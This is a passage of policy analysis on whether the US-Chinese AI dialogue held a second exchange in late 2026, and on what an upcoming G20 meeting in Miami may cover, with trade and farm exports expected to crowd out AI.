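US and Chinese officials met by video on 13 November, but Ng makes clear that this was the first meeting of the Board of Trade. China's commerce ministry announced the meeting six days later, along with plans for a working group on agriculture to meet soon. It had announced the first AI dialogue within a week of the New York talks. If a second dialogue had taken place in the usual way, the ministry would probably have announced that too.

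The most likely explanation is that the two governments counted the Shenzhen summit as the November exchange. Bessent had said that the presidents' meeting would advance the dialogue. In the September texts, the governments had promised only an exchange of views, and Trump and Xi did exchange views on AI. If so, both governments kept their promise, but only formally, because a few minutes of an hour-long summit is too little time to compare ways of testing a model.

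Lower-ranking officials may also have met quietly in Shenzhen. Bessent was there, and a private first discussion of testing methods would make sense, since neither side would want to publicise what it finds hard to measure. But he was eager to list achievements on CNBC, and Reuters does not report him mentioning such a meeting. It is also possible that the talks were delayed. The new chip rule would have given Beijing a reason to delay them, although there is no evidence that Beijing did so.

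Little of what Bessent had outlined on 10 November had appeared by early December. Human control came up in Shenzhen, but in a different form from the one he had described. Neither government is known to have announced an exchange of testing methods or supplied the missing details of the incident channel. If the dialogue had a second exchange, it led to no visible progress on the channel. Some of this work may be happening privately, and a few weeks is a short time for two large bureaucracies.

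### The G20 meeting in Miami

Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Neither government is known to have published an AI agenda for the meeting. According to Xiong, the presidents agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between the two countries. The plan could include the incident channel or the military agreement, but the readout does not link either to the plan or give a deadline for it.

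Trade is likely to take up much of the time. The two sides did not complete their proposed tariff cuts in Shenzhen. AsiaOne reports that they seem to have left both the cuts and the future of the trade truce to the Miami meeting. BigGo Finance says the presidents had already agreed to maintain the truce, but it gives no new end date. The truce currently ends on 10 January 2027.

Republican losses in the November midterm elections also give Trump a domestic reason to put farm exports first. George Chen of The Asia Group told Ng that agricultural trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might want to build trust by starting with something easy. This is sensible for the relationship as a whole, but it could mean another summit at which the presidents mention AI only briefly, while the officials who are supposed to run the AI channel spend their time on soybeans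 and a truce with less than a month left.
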